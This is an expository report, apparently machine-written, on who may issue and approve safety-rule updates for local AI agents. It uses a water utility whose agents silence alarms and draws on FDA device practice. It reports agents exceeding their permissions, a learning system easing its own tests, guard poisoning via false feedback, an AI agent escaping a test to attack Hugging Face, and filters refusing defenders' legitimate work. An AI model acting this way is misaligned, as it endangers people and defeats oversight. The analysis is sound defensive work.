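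The test rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for lost usefulness. It was less informative than this count suggests, because eight of the 20 rejections concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, on which the edits did almost no harm, and seven of those eight were for tiny differences in usefulness. Such a test could also delay an urgent fix for no good reason.

Pei and colleagues state several other limits. The test uses simple averages and gives no statistical guarantee. It can accept an edit that makes one kind of violation more common, as long as another kind remains the worst. Rejecting an edit also keeps instructions that may already be failing, as Qwen's did in 21 of 140 runs. The 29 test cases came from families that the researchers already knew. Small samples can also miss violations. A version that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs has about a 19 percent chance of getting through 16 independent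 runs without a violation.

In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote the second edit for GPT-5.6 Luna and cut violations from 9 in 84 runs to none. A broad rule that the researchers had written by hand did equally well, so operators who already know what to forbid can write the rule themselves.

### False reports and lasting mistakes

Kim and colleagues simulated wrong reports by reversing a random share of them. Someone trying to poison the system, by teaching it bad rules through false feedback, would choose the reports more carefully. A technician tired of refusals might keep reporting that the guard should have let an agent mute an alarm, and five uncontradicted reports are enough to create a general rule that permits it. Honest users' reports may also make the guard more permissive, because a refusal interrupts their work while a wrongly permitted action can go unnoticed.

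False reports can take effect more quickly through LiSA's narrow rules. The system creates these rules wherever two similar cases have opposite verdicts, so one false report can produce an exception if it contradicts a true report about a similar case. The guard receives the number of reports supporting the exception but can apply it immediately.

A system can also learn bad lessons from accurate records. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may store a successful method without the conditions that made it safe. For example, an agent might reasonably mute an alarm on a pump that technicians have shut down for repair. If the stored lesson is "mute the alarm during repairs", the agent may later mute the alarm on a pump that is still running while being repaired.

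Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Pei and colleagues deleted a travel entry from their assistant's memory, and it reappeared after 11 idle minutes, probably because the software had extracted it again from the original message. LiSA rebuilds its rules from stored reports and earlier drafts, so a deleted rule could return in the same way. The operator needs a record linking each rule to its sources, and has to delete those sources along with the rule.

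An operator can make poisoning harder by tying reports to named users and counting repeated reports from one person only once. LiSA also allows separate evidence thresholds for rules that permit and rules that refuse, though Kim and colleagues haven't shown how well this works. For alarms, it is sensible to require more evidence to permit something than to refuse it. But refusals can be dangerous too, as with the backup pump, so a person should review both kinds of rule when they affect the pumps.

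### Why the approver must be out of reach

Gong and colleagues argue that whoever proposes a lasting change should not be able to approve it. If the change affects the tests or the update procedure, approval must come from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. A bad lesson about alarms affects only alarms, but a change that weakens the approval test can let in any number of bad lessons later, and the test results will still look good. This can happen without malice, because a learning system that gets credit for passing tests and can edit them can improve its score by making them easier.

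SafeCoEvo bars changes to the evaluator, but its safeguards rely partly on written instructions, which a language model can fail to follow. It automatically checks only the format of a proposed edit, so a correctly formatted but harmful lesson could pass. File permissions are a firmer barrier. The tests, the thresholds, the stored reports and the command that activates a rule should belong to a separate account, and neither the agent nor the learning software should be able to modify them.

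Using a second model as the approver isn't enough if both models miss the same kinds of violations. In the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the faulty instructions and also helped judge the result, alongside fixed checks. It could have missed the same violation in both steps.

Gong and colleagues give the example of a power-grid controller that adapts to typical loads and performs better from day to day, but handles rare failures less well. Reports from ordinary operation would not reveal this decline. An engineer at the utility could run every version of the rules through the same simulated emergencies before approving them.

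### One site's experience is small

Each pumping station's ten agents together take 3,000 actions a day. If they silence an alarm once in 100,000 actions, a station can expect 0.9 cases a month and has a 41 percent chance of seeing none. Collecting five cases would take one station about five and a half months and the utility's 40 stations together about four days. If staff notice only one case in ten, it would take one station more than four and a half years and all 40 stations about six weeks.

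A company with many customers can learn much faster than a single station. At Sangfor, Ming and colleagues start retraining a guard only when they have at least 30 examples of a new threat. A single station would need nearly three years to collect that many, even if staff noticed every case. Sangfor then takes 16 to 24 hours to adapt the guard, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

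Separate learning also makes the stations' rules diverge. After a year, the utility could have 40 different sets of rules, and engineers could infer little about one station from a test at another. Some variation is useful because stations differ in their equipment and contractors. The utility can keep a common rule set for all stations and list each station's additions separately, so that engineers can see the differences.

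Operators can train a guard together without exchanging their records. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard for teams of agents. Each operator trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server, which combines them. The paper scores guards on how reliably they rank unsafe episodes above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, an existing guard scored 0.51, then 0.70 after retraining on records from that benchmark. The jointly trained guard scored 0.73. When four operators did different kinds of work, a guard trained on one kind failed on the others, but the jointly trained guard scored within 0.03 of one trained on all the records together.

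However, a person can't read a change in weights, so an operator who accepts one has to trust the other participants or test the result thoroughly. Written rules are easier to review and can work with more than one model. Pei and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B repaired instructions developed on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Under stronger attacks, violations fell from 58 to 15 in 84 runs. The improvement carried over to the second model, but 15 violations are still too many to rely on the instructions alone.

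Shared rules can still expose private data. LiSA prompts its rule-writing model to leave names out of general rules, but its narrow rules can contain details of the original cases, including people's names. A reviewer should remove such details before a rule leaves the site. The receiving site gets the rule as an outside update, so someone there has to decide whether to accept it.

### When local learning is enough

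Local learning is enough when mistakes are frequent and easy to notice, a few of them do little harm, and the right answer depends on the site. The utility could use it to train the guard on how its technicians phrase requests, or which details a contractor may receive.

Learning on the device is not enough for silenced alarms. Missing one alarm may lead to serious damage before anyone reports it, and one station's reports may never include a behavior already found at another. The utility should at least pool the reports from all 40 stations, which technicians can collect on their monthly visits. An engineer can then review the proposed rules and install them in the next maintenance window. LiSA's daily changes would be quicker, but they would alter the agents' behavior between windows without that review.

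Even pooled learning depends on incidents occurring first. The utility has already received a warning from elsewhere, so it can write the alarm rule before any of its own stations has an incident.

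## Deciding who may issue, approve and refuse an update

The utility can write its own alarm rule because the danger is easy to describe. For many other dangers, the utility will depend on the company that publishes its agents, and somebody has to decide whether that company may install updates or only offer them. That decision concerns sovereignty, which here means the final say over what an AI system may do. The security research group Cisco Talos calls this "operational sovereignty" when an organization has it. Data sovereignty is separate and concerns where an organization's data is stored and how others treat it.

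### What a remote update can take away

A person can claim the final say over a device, an organization over its operations, and a state over the systems in its territory. When these claims conflict, an employer may overrule an employee about the agent on a company laptop, and the law may overrule the employer. The table gives invented examples of what a person, an organization and a state could each lose if someone else controls an update.

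| Who has the final say | Function | Data | Lawful uses | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person over a device | The agent can no longer edit the owner's files | A new rule sends private documents to the publisher for checking | A guard refuses a novelist's questions about poisons | The agent stops when a subscription lapses |
| An organization over its operations | Maintenance agents can no longer adjust pumps | Maintenance records go to an outside company | A filter stops security staff from studying an attack | A faulty update halts work until the next maintenance window |
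| A state over systems on its soil | Public services lose a tool they rely on | Records about citizens leave the country | Rules written for another country's law block what its own law allows | A foreign government orders the publisher to switch the agents off |

The publisher may have good reasons for such a change, since sending documents out for checking might well catch more attacks. The owner loses sovereignty only if they cannot refuse the change.

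### The Hugging Face case

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how a lawful use can be lost. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent, then collected access credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

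To find out what the attacker had done, the staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The hosted models' filters blocked this work, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an incident.

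Hugging Face's staff could not change the filters that were blocking them, and they did not get an exception in time. OpenAI admitted the company to a program that gives trusted defenders fuller access, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). But OpenAI announced this on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, and the refusals had come from another provider. Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused "a large part of that work", so some requests evidently got through.

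The case involved filters on someone else's servers, not an update, so it shows the effect of outside control but is weak evidence of how often updates cause such trouble. It also doesn't show that the filters were wrong overall. Attackers have tricked models into helping them by posing as defenders, as AsiaOne notes, and a filter that accepted every such claim would help them again. Hugging Face itself wrote that the incident is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It is also unclear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, writes that switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay.

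Running the model locally helped because Hugging Face also controlled the rules around it. If a publisher can change a local agent's guard at any time, the agent could refuse the same work. Cisco Talos similarly says that an organization with operational sovereignty may still want safeguards, but sets them itself.

### Four ways to divide the power

The table compares four arrangements for deciding which updates a local agent installs. Operators can combine them, and most will probably want different arrangements for different controls.

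| Arrangement | Speed | Who can abuse it | If the publisher disappears | If the publisher falls under foreign orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher installs at will | Hours for connected agents | The publisher, a thief with its signing key, or a government that can give it orders | Fixes stop; the agents keep running unless they need a license renewed | The order can reach every connected agent |
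| The operator approves each update | Depends on the operator's review | An operator that refuses needed fixes or loosens its own rules | The operator keeps the current rules and has to write new ones | The operator can refuse a harmful update but may receive no good ones |
| Several parties must sign | Depends on the slowest signer needed | Enough signers acting together, or a few who refuse to sign | The others can continue if the scheme doesn't require the publisher's signature | The others can withhold their signatures |
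| A public authority can compel | As little as a day | The authority | The authority can order a fix, but someone still has to write it | Two governments may give contradictory orders |

Letting the publisher install updates at will suits many private owners. An owner who never reads update notes is probably safer with automatic fixes, provided the owner can turn them off. For an organization with dangerous machinery, the same arrangement gives an outsider control over that machinery, and the outsider may not be free to decide how to use that control.

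A government can act quickly through a publisher. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive forbidding any foreign national to access its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day because it saw no other way to comply. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, though the company understood that it was about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

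Fable came back on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add new guardrails and classifiers, as Johnson reported for CyberScoop. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers in other countries had no say in these decisions and lost access to Fable for 19 days.

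These were hosted models, and an open model already on a customer's machine would have kept running. But a publisher that can update local agents at will could receive the same kind of order and carry it out through an update. Running an agent locally protects continuity only if the operator can refuse updates and the agent doesn't need regular permission to keep working.

Operator approval gives that protection. It also guards against what Cisco Talos calls model drift, in which a provider's unannounced changes subtly alter how a system behaves. But the operator may be unable to judge an update. A small company can judge a one-line rule but not a new guard model, so its approval of the model may mean little. The operator may also be careless, or may loosen a rule that protects other people because it finds the rule a nuisance. If a water utility lets its agents silence alarms to save staff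 time, its customers bear much of the risk.

Requiring several signatures limits what any one party can do alone. If an update needs *k* signatures from *n* signers, an attacker must obtain *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 signers can block the update by refusing. When all three of three signers must agree, an attacker needs three keys, but any one signer can block every update, including a repair. Requiring only two of three reduces the number of keys an attacker needs to two, but it lets updates continue if one signer is lost. Two of three is usually the better choice for a site that may still be running after its publisher is gone.

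Of the four, only compulsion by a public authority can protect the public from an operator who refuses a necessary fix. Anthropic objected to the June order but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in asking for these conditions, but they are sensible for updates too. An operator that must install a rule within a day needs to know what danger the rule addresses, if only to check that the rule works.

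An authority can exercise this power in two ways. It can order operators to install a rule and penalize those who don't, or it can hold a key that lets it install the rule directly. Using the key is faster, but anyone who stole it, or an insider who misused it, could change agents across a country. A legal duty leaves installation to the operator, who may notice, for example, that the rule would stop a pump. Except in rare emergencies, the legal duty is safer, whether or not the operator also has a statutory right to postpone or opt out.

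### Forced updates built into hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what it would take to enforce updatable rules against an unwilling owner. It proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. The guarantee processor could prove to outsiders how the owner uses the chip, for example that no training run exceeded an agreed size, or enforce a set of rules by blocking work that breaks them.

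The proposal is for agreements between states about the most powerful AI, and nobody has built the complete system. Aarne and Petrie (2025) say in the third part of the work, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that enforcement belongs only on specialized AI chips, not on personal devices. A pumping station would therefore have no use for the hardware, but the question of who may change the rules still applies there.

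*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that updates have to be forced if a chip must enforce new rules, because owners could otherwise choose not to install them. Voluntary updates are enough if the chip only has to prove which rules it is running, since anyone who asks can see that an owner has kept the old ones.

Letting the old rules expire would force the owner to update. Each set of rules would last for a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip would lock if the owner had not installed a newer set by then. This works without an internet connection, since the owner can transfer the update file by any means. A command to stop would be less reliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command.

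But if a chip stops working when it doesn't receive new rules, whoever can withhold those rules can switch it off. Aarne and Petrie consider a scheme in which every major state has to sign each update. One state could then refuse to sign until the others gave it what it wanted. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could do even more harm by refusing, since everyone else's chips would lock. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the current rules when the signers can't agree on new ones. This only partly solves the problem, because with three signers, two could still join forces to extort concessions from the third.

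Another remedy is a permanent set of basic rules to which the chip returns when the current rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee the owner some uses that no later rule could remove. The permanent rules would be hard to get right, because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in them afterward.

The original idea also included limits on what future updates could contain, so that no later rule could, for instance, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues conclude that such limits are most likely not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in that language, and a bottom layer of software that is correct from the start and never changes. Even if this worked, the people who make the rules might choose not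 to limit themselves.

Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty. An agreement on such rules could also be less stable than one based on verification, a point they support with a simple model of two rival states. In the model, winning an AI race is worth *U* to a state, and keeping the agreement is worth 1. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *p*, and the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe, is *w*. A state gains by breaking the agreement only if *U*(1 − *p*)*w* is greater than 1. With *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, *w* has to exceed about 0.74.

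Under a verification agreement, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, so *w* stays fairly close to one half. Under enforced rules, *w* is higher because a state that secretly unlocks its chips races against rivals whose chips are still locked. In the model, losing the race is no better than catastrophe, which probably makes both kinds of agreement look more stable than they would be.

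Petrie and colleagues still discuss enforced rules as an option, but they judge that for owners who don't want their chips to report on them, the best design would probably offer only verification, with no mechanism for forced updates. The owner might also voluntarily accept a rule that even the owner can't remove for a fixed period. The equivalent for local agents would let an operator prove to an insurer or regulator which rules its agents run, without letting anyone else change those rules.

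### Automatic tightening

One compromise between speed and consent is to install stricter rules automatically but ask the operator before installing looser ones. If the utility's publisher sent a ban on silencing alarms, the ban would take effect at once. If a thief used the publisher's key to send permission to silence alarms, the agents would wait for the utility's approval.

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) develop a related idea for robots that keep learning. The operator signs a contract that fixes what the robot may do. The robot can learn new skills within those limits on its own, but any change that would give it more authority needs the operator's signature. They note that some existing systems reduce agents' privileges automatically but require human confirmation to expand them.

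Microsoft has devised a rule that would prevent outside updates from loosening existing controls. Its toolkit for governing agents, AGT, lets an organization set a policy for one folder and a more specific policy for a folder inside it. Under *ADR 0014* (2026), the inner policy cannot override a prohibition in the outer one. *Architecture Decision Records* lists this decision as accepted, which means the toolkit already works this way. Azure Policy, which governs Microsoft's cloud, follows the same principle, as does a standard method of combining access rules in which any refusal overrides approvals.

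Microsoft's proposal *ADR 0029* (May 2026) would extend the principle to rule bundles, the signed packages of rules that publishers send out. The software would collect the prohibitions from every bundle and its dependencies before considering any permissions. No bundle could remove another's prohibition, override it, lower its priority or narrow its scope. If one bundle permitted something that another prohibited, the prohibition would apply.

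Under the proposal, each operator keeps a trust root, which is its own list of accepted publishers and keys. The list starts empty, and the operator adds the publishers it chooses. The operator also records the exact fingerprint of each approved bundle, and its agents load only those bundles, so updates are not automatic. An operator that wanted stricter bundles to load automatically would have to add an exception for them.

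The proposed rule compares only bundles that are loaded together. If version 2 of a bundle leaves out a prohibition that was in version 1, and no other loaded bundle contains it, the prohibition appears to lapse. An operator should therefore compare each new version with the one it replaces and treat a missing prohibition as a loosening of the controls. Microsoft plans a tool that would show such differences.

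Software can recognize a stricter rule set only if "stricter" has an exact meaning. A reasonable definition is that the new rules allow only actions that the old rules allowed. This is easy to check for plain lists of actions but harder when rules have conditions, since changing "do not silence alarms" to "do not silence alarms at night" adds words to the prohibition but loosens it.

The publisher's description of an update is not reliable enough for this purpose, so Microsoft's software would ignore it and determine from the rules themselves whether a bundle affects, for example, network access or spending.

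An experiment by Qin and colleagues shows why labels are a poor basis for such decisions, although it tested actions rather than updates. They tried 32 disguised forbidden actions on four kinds of monitor. One that checked only the names of actions let through 75 percent, and two that looked for suspicious text or file paths let through 50 and 25 percent. The fourth, which the researchers designed themselves, traced what each action touched and let none through. It works only with a restricted set of actions whose effects software can follow.

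Nobody can show in advance that an update to a guard model will allow nothing new, because new weights may make the model stricter about some requests and more lenient about others. Such an update should therefore always need the operator's consent.

### When a prohibition does the damage

The main objection to automatic tightening is that stricter controls are not always safer. The rule "Agents may not send commands to pumps" is stricter by any test, but it could flood a street in a storm. Someone who stole the publisher's key could not make the agents do anything new, but could stop all 400 of them, which may seriously harm a utility that relies on them.

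Sensible prohibitions can also combine to stop the agents, even when no thief is involved. Suppose one publisher forbids agents to store logs at the station, to protect privacy. Another forbids them to send logs elsewhere, to prevent leaks. The utility forbids any action that leaves no log. Together, these rules forbid every action. Since prohibitions always override permissions, adding a permission won't help, and someone has to remove or rewrite one of the rules.

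One response is to limit each publisher to certain subjects. Microsoft's proposal includes such limits, and in its example an outside community publisher may add permissions and content filters but no prohibitions. This would block unwanted bans, but also useful ones such as the alarm rule. Microsoft's categories, which include network access, spending and content filters, are also too broad for a pumping station. The utility would need to let a publisher restrict the use of alarms but not pumps.

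The utility could go further and list a few essential actions that no outside rule may forbid, such as starting a backup pump when the water reaches a certain level. This resembles the bill of rights that Petrie and colleagues describe, and has a similar drawback. If the agents misuse an essential action, no publisher can quickly forbid it. The utility can still change its own list, and until it does, a fixed limit in the pump's controller can prevent the worst misuse.

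Operators also need a way to appeal against a bad rule. The Hugging Face case suggests that asking the provider for an exception is too slow during an emergency, so the operator should be able to suspend the rule first and appeal afterward. Microsoft's proposal allows for this, because an operator can block any bundle or signing key without the publisher's agreement. But if every technician could suspend any rule, the prohibitions would protect very little, so the utility might reserve this power for the engineer on duty and record each use.

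The last reply is to make automatic prohibitions temporary. A new ban could lapse after 60 days unless the operator confirms it, so that a mistaken ban doesn't remain just because nobody removed it. When a ban expires, the agent regains an ability, whereas in the hardware proposal the chip locks when its rules expire. A necessary ban could lapse because nobody reads the reminder, so the software should warn the operator well before the expiry date.

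Microsoft's proposal has the more dangerous kind of expiry date. By default, the software refuses to load a bundle more than 365 days old. If a publisher went out of business, its last bundle would stop loading once it passed that age, even if the rules were still good. The operator can raise the limit, but only if they know it exists.

Aarne and Petrie also consider the reverse of automatic tightening, an arrangement in which rules can only become looser. This happens by itself if updates are voluntary and owners install only those that give them more freedom. The arrangement protects owners from abusive new restrictions and suits a system that starts with very few permissions and gains more as experience shows them to be safe. But nobody can force a repair if the original rules contain a mistake. The utility, for example, would get the alarm update only if it chose to install it.

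### What the water utility should choose

If the publisher could install updates at will, it could in principle send the alarm rule within hours. But the stations have no routine outside connection, so the utility would first have to create one. That would remove one of its best fixed limits, the lack of any route to the internet, and expose all 40 stations to any order the publisher received. Getting protection up to 30 days earlier does not justify these risks.

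Under operator approval, an engineer reads the rule, tests it and has technicians install it in the next window. The rule is short enough for the engineer to understand completely. If the publisher disappears, the agents continue under their current rules and the utility can write its own. Operator approval can delay an update by up to a month.

Requiring several signatures makes sense for changes that the utility can't easily judge or that could do great harm. For a new guard model, the second signature could come from an independent tester. Few utilities could afford one alone, but several might share the cost. Cisco Talos similarly suggests that companies in one sector could jointly fund and govern an AI model for security work. It warns that the members would have to agree on a safety policy and would all need the shared system at once during a crisis, problems that a shared tester would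 also have.

A water regulator could set a date by which every utility must stop its agents from silencing high-priority alarms. The order would also apply to utilities that had ignored the warning. The regulator should not hold a key that lets it update the stations directly, because the stations differ and a rule that is harmless at one may stop a pump at another.

Operator approval is therefore the best basis, with exceptions for particular kinds of change. The utility could divide the decisions as follows.

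| Change | Who must approve it | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An outside ban on using alarms or sending messages | The publisher only | Lapses after 60 days unless the utility confirms it; the duty engineer can suspend it |
| An outside ban that affects pumps | The publisher and a utility engineer | The engineer first tries it in a simulated storm |
| A rule the utility writes itself, if it is stricter | A utility engineer | The publisher's approval is not needed |
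| A new permission, or the removal of a ban | Two people at the utility | Neither may be the person who proposed it |
| A new guard model | A utility engineer and an independent tester | The utility keeps the old model in case the new one fails |

The list has to stay short. Qin and colleagues warn that people who must sign too often start to treat signing as a formality. They suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits the operator has already accepted. The first row applies this lighter approval to alarms and messages.

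At these stations, automatic tightening saves only an engineer's review time, because a technician still has to carry the file to each station and the utility allows changes only once a month. To protect the agents sooner, the utility would have to open an extra maintenance window, which is worth the disruption only if the danger is urgent.

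## Sorting reports by urgency: what medical-device rules offer

Whether the utility should open an extra maintenance window depends on how urgent the danger is. Manufacturers of medical devices have had to judge this kind of urgency for years. Like a local agent, an insulin pump or a bedside monitor runs on someone else's premises, can injure people if it goes wrong, and may be in use when a fix arrives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) describes how a manufacturer can decide which security problems need an urgent fix and which can wait for a routine update. "Postmarket" means after the device has gone on sale.

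### From a report to a finding

The procedure begins with a signal, any information that a device has or may have a security weakness. Signals can come from the manufacturer's investigations, customer complaints, outside researchers, government response teams or other industries. The manufacturer then takes three steps.

1. It rates exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use the weakness. The FDA suggests a tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which asks, for example, whether an attacker needs physical access and whether working attack code exists.
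2. It rates how badly a patient could be hurt if someone did use the weakness. The FDA offers a five-level scale for this.
3. It combines the two ratings and decides whether the risk is controlled, meaning low enough to accept, or uncontrolled.

| Severity | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment |
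| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

Each manufacturer draws its own line between controlled and uncontrolled risk and should document how it does so. Some cases will fall close to the line, but the FDA still recommends classifying each risk as one or the other, not as "moderate".

Often nobody knows how likely an attack is. Device makers have traditionally used a reasonable worst-case estimate or assumed that the harm will happen, which sets its probability to one. The FDA accepts both methods but suggests a scoring system instead. Scores still separate easy attacks from hard ones. If every probability is one, only severity affects the ranking, so a flaw that anyone on the internet could exploit ranks no higher than an equally severe one that requires an hour alone with the device.

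The ratings reflect protections already in place, including compensating controls. A compensating control is a safeguard outside the device's design that the user sets up on site because the device lacks adequate built-in protection. For example, a hospital may change its network settings so that outsiders can't reach a vulnerable device. This works only if the device can work safely without the network.

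### What follows from each finding

If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can fix the weakness with a routine update. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to get FDA review in advance or report the change, although makers of some high-risk devices list such changes in an annual report.

If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should reduce it as quickly as possible and must normally report it to the FDA. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting requirement if four conditions are met.

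1. The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious harm connected with the weakness.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the weakness, it warns its customers, identifies interim compensating controls and plans a fix.
3. Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer fixes the weakness, confirms that the fix works and distributes it.
4. It is an active member of an information-sharing body, through which companies warn each other of threats, and sends that body its customer notices.

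In effect, the FDA requires less paperwork from manufacturers that act quickly and openly. Both time limits are maximums, since the manufacturer should act "as soon as possible". Neither the interim controls nor the fix may create more risk than the original weakness. If the manufacturer does nothing, the FDA may treat the device as violating federal law.

Two of the FDA's examples involve the same weakness, an unused communication port left open. In one, another feature of the device stops attackers from remotely loading their own firmware (the device's built-in software). An attacker would need physical access, so the risk is controlled and closing the port is a routine update. In the other, the device has no such protection and an attacker could make it unsafe. That risk is uncontrolled even though the manufacturer knows of no injuries, so the 30-day and 60-day limits apply.

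In another example, a manufacturer discovers a weakness that affects a device's essential function, but the manufacturer has no patch yet. As a compensating control, it tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control. The manufacturer decides that hospitals can't work this way in the long term, so it distributes a patch within 60 days.

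The manufacturer meets the 60-day deadline by distributing the fix. A hospital that installs it a month later has been exposed for up to 90 days, or has had to rely on the interim control for longer. The FDA expects manufacturers to follow up with users as needed, but sets no deadline for installing the fix on every device.

### What is advice and what is law

The 2016 procedure is advice, though the reporting duty behind it is binding. Congress made some of the manufacturer's other tasks mandatory in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, does not include the 30-day or 60-day limit.

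| Subject | Required by section 524B | Recommended by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| New weaknesses | A plan to find and address them in a reasonable time | A plan that names the people responsible and the time needed to release patches |
| Weaknesses that are unacceptable but not critical | Updates on a regular cycle that the manufacturer can justify | A cycle whose length depends mainly on risk |
| Critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risk | Updates as soon as possible, outside the regular cycle | Notice within 30 days and a fix within 60, in return for relief from reporting |
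| Software components | A list of them, including commercial and open-source ones | A machine-readable list that also shows how long each supplier will support its component |

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It doesn't cover applications for approval submitted before 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An older device comes under the law only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current advice on new devices, describes failure to meet the update duties as a prohibited act. The law places these duties on manufacturers and doesn't require hospitals to install the updates they receive.

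The FDA's current advice is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 edition in February. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the new edition added no technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new quality management rules. The guidance covers what a manufacturer should show before selling a device, including how the device will receive updates.

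The FDA wants devices to have spare storage and processing power for future patches, and manufacturers to plan for interrupted updates. Manufacturers should be able to issue security fixes separately from new features. They should also keep the tools they used to build and test the original product, and know what they will do if a supplier goes out of business. These practices would suit an agent's publisher equally well.

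The FDA also interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. A device with a USB port qualifies, because someone could use the port to make a connection, even if the manufacturer didn't intend it. By that standard, the utility's agents would count as able to connect if technicians can plug a memory stick into the computers they run on.

Manufacturers should also track three figures: the share of known weaknesses they have patched, the time from finding a weakness to patching it, and, as far as they know it, the time from releasing a patch to its installation on all devices. An operator of agents should watch the last figure most closely. If fixes arrive at random times and the utility installs them once a month, the installation delay is 15 days on average and 30 at most, however fast the publisher works.

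### How well the system has worked

The evidence that these rules work is thin and mostly indirect. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, cites the health department's view that attackers have not commonly exploited weaknesses in medical devices in recorded hospital incidents, though the department still considers the devices a concern. This is consistent with the rules working, but attackers may have easier ways into a hospital, and hospitals may not always notice when an attacker got in through a device.

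In 2018, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that the FDA's procedures for handling security problems in devices already on sale were insufficient, and that the agency had not adequately tested how it would respond to an emergency, according to the American Hospital Association. The audit focused on the FDA's internal processes and did not measure how quickly manufacturers fixed their devices.

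Some of the FDA's difficulties extend beyond security. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) identifies limitations in how the agency oversees recalls of all kinds. GAO has kept the FDA's oversight of medical products on its list of high-risk government programs since 2009, in part because of staffing problems that it says the FDA has only partly solved. A regulator for AI agents would also need enough staff, and would probably receive reports about many more kinds of product.

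The system does lead to action in individual cases. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a November 2026 recall of a widely used medical imaging program because of a critical security flaw. But one recall can't show how soon most hospitals get protection, so the case for borrowing the FDA's method rests more on its clear logic than on proven results.

### Rating the silenced alarms

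Suppose the water utility treats the alarm report as a signal. Its engineers first check whether their agents use the same model as those in the report and have similar tools. They then go through the factors the FDA lists from the scoring system.

| Factor | Answer for the alarm report |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | No attacker is needed; the agent is already connected to the alarm system |
| Attack complexity | Low, because the behavior occurs during ordinary tasks |
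| Privileges required | None beyond those the agent already has |
| User interaction | None, apart from giving the agent a task |
| Scope | Changed, because a fault in the agent affects another system |
| Effect on confidentiality | None |
| Effect on integrity | High, because the alarm system no longer shows the true state of the station |
| Effect on availability | High, because a silenced alarm can't warn anyone |
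| Maturity of attack code | Doesn't apply; the engineers ask instead whether anyone can reproduce the behavior |
| Available remedy | A work-around: take away the agents' right to silence alarms |
| Confidence in the report | Reasonable, but the utility has not confirmed a case of its own |

Several of these factors assume an attacker, so a numerical score would be misleading. The engineers should still rate the behavior as easy to trigger, because it needs no special access, skill or preparation.

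Severity depends on which alarm the agent silences. The FDA's five severity levels cover only injuries to patients, but its general definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment. A utility should use the broader definition and consider the worst plausible result.

| Alarm | Worst plausible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to change a filter | A technician changes it a week late | Negligible |
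| Overheating pump | The pump fails and a crew has to replace it | Serious, counting damage to property |
| Loss of pressure | Dirty water enters the pipes and customers become dangerously ill | Critical |
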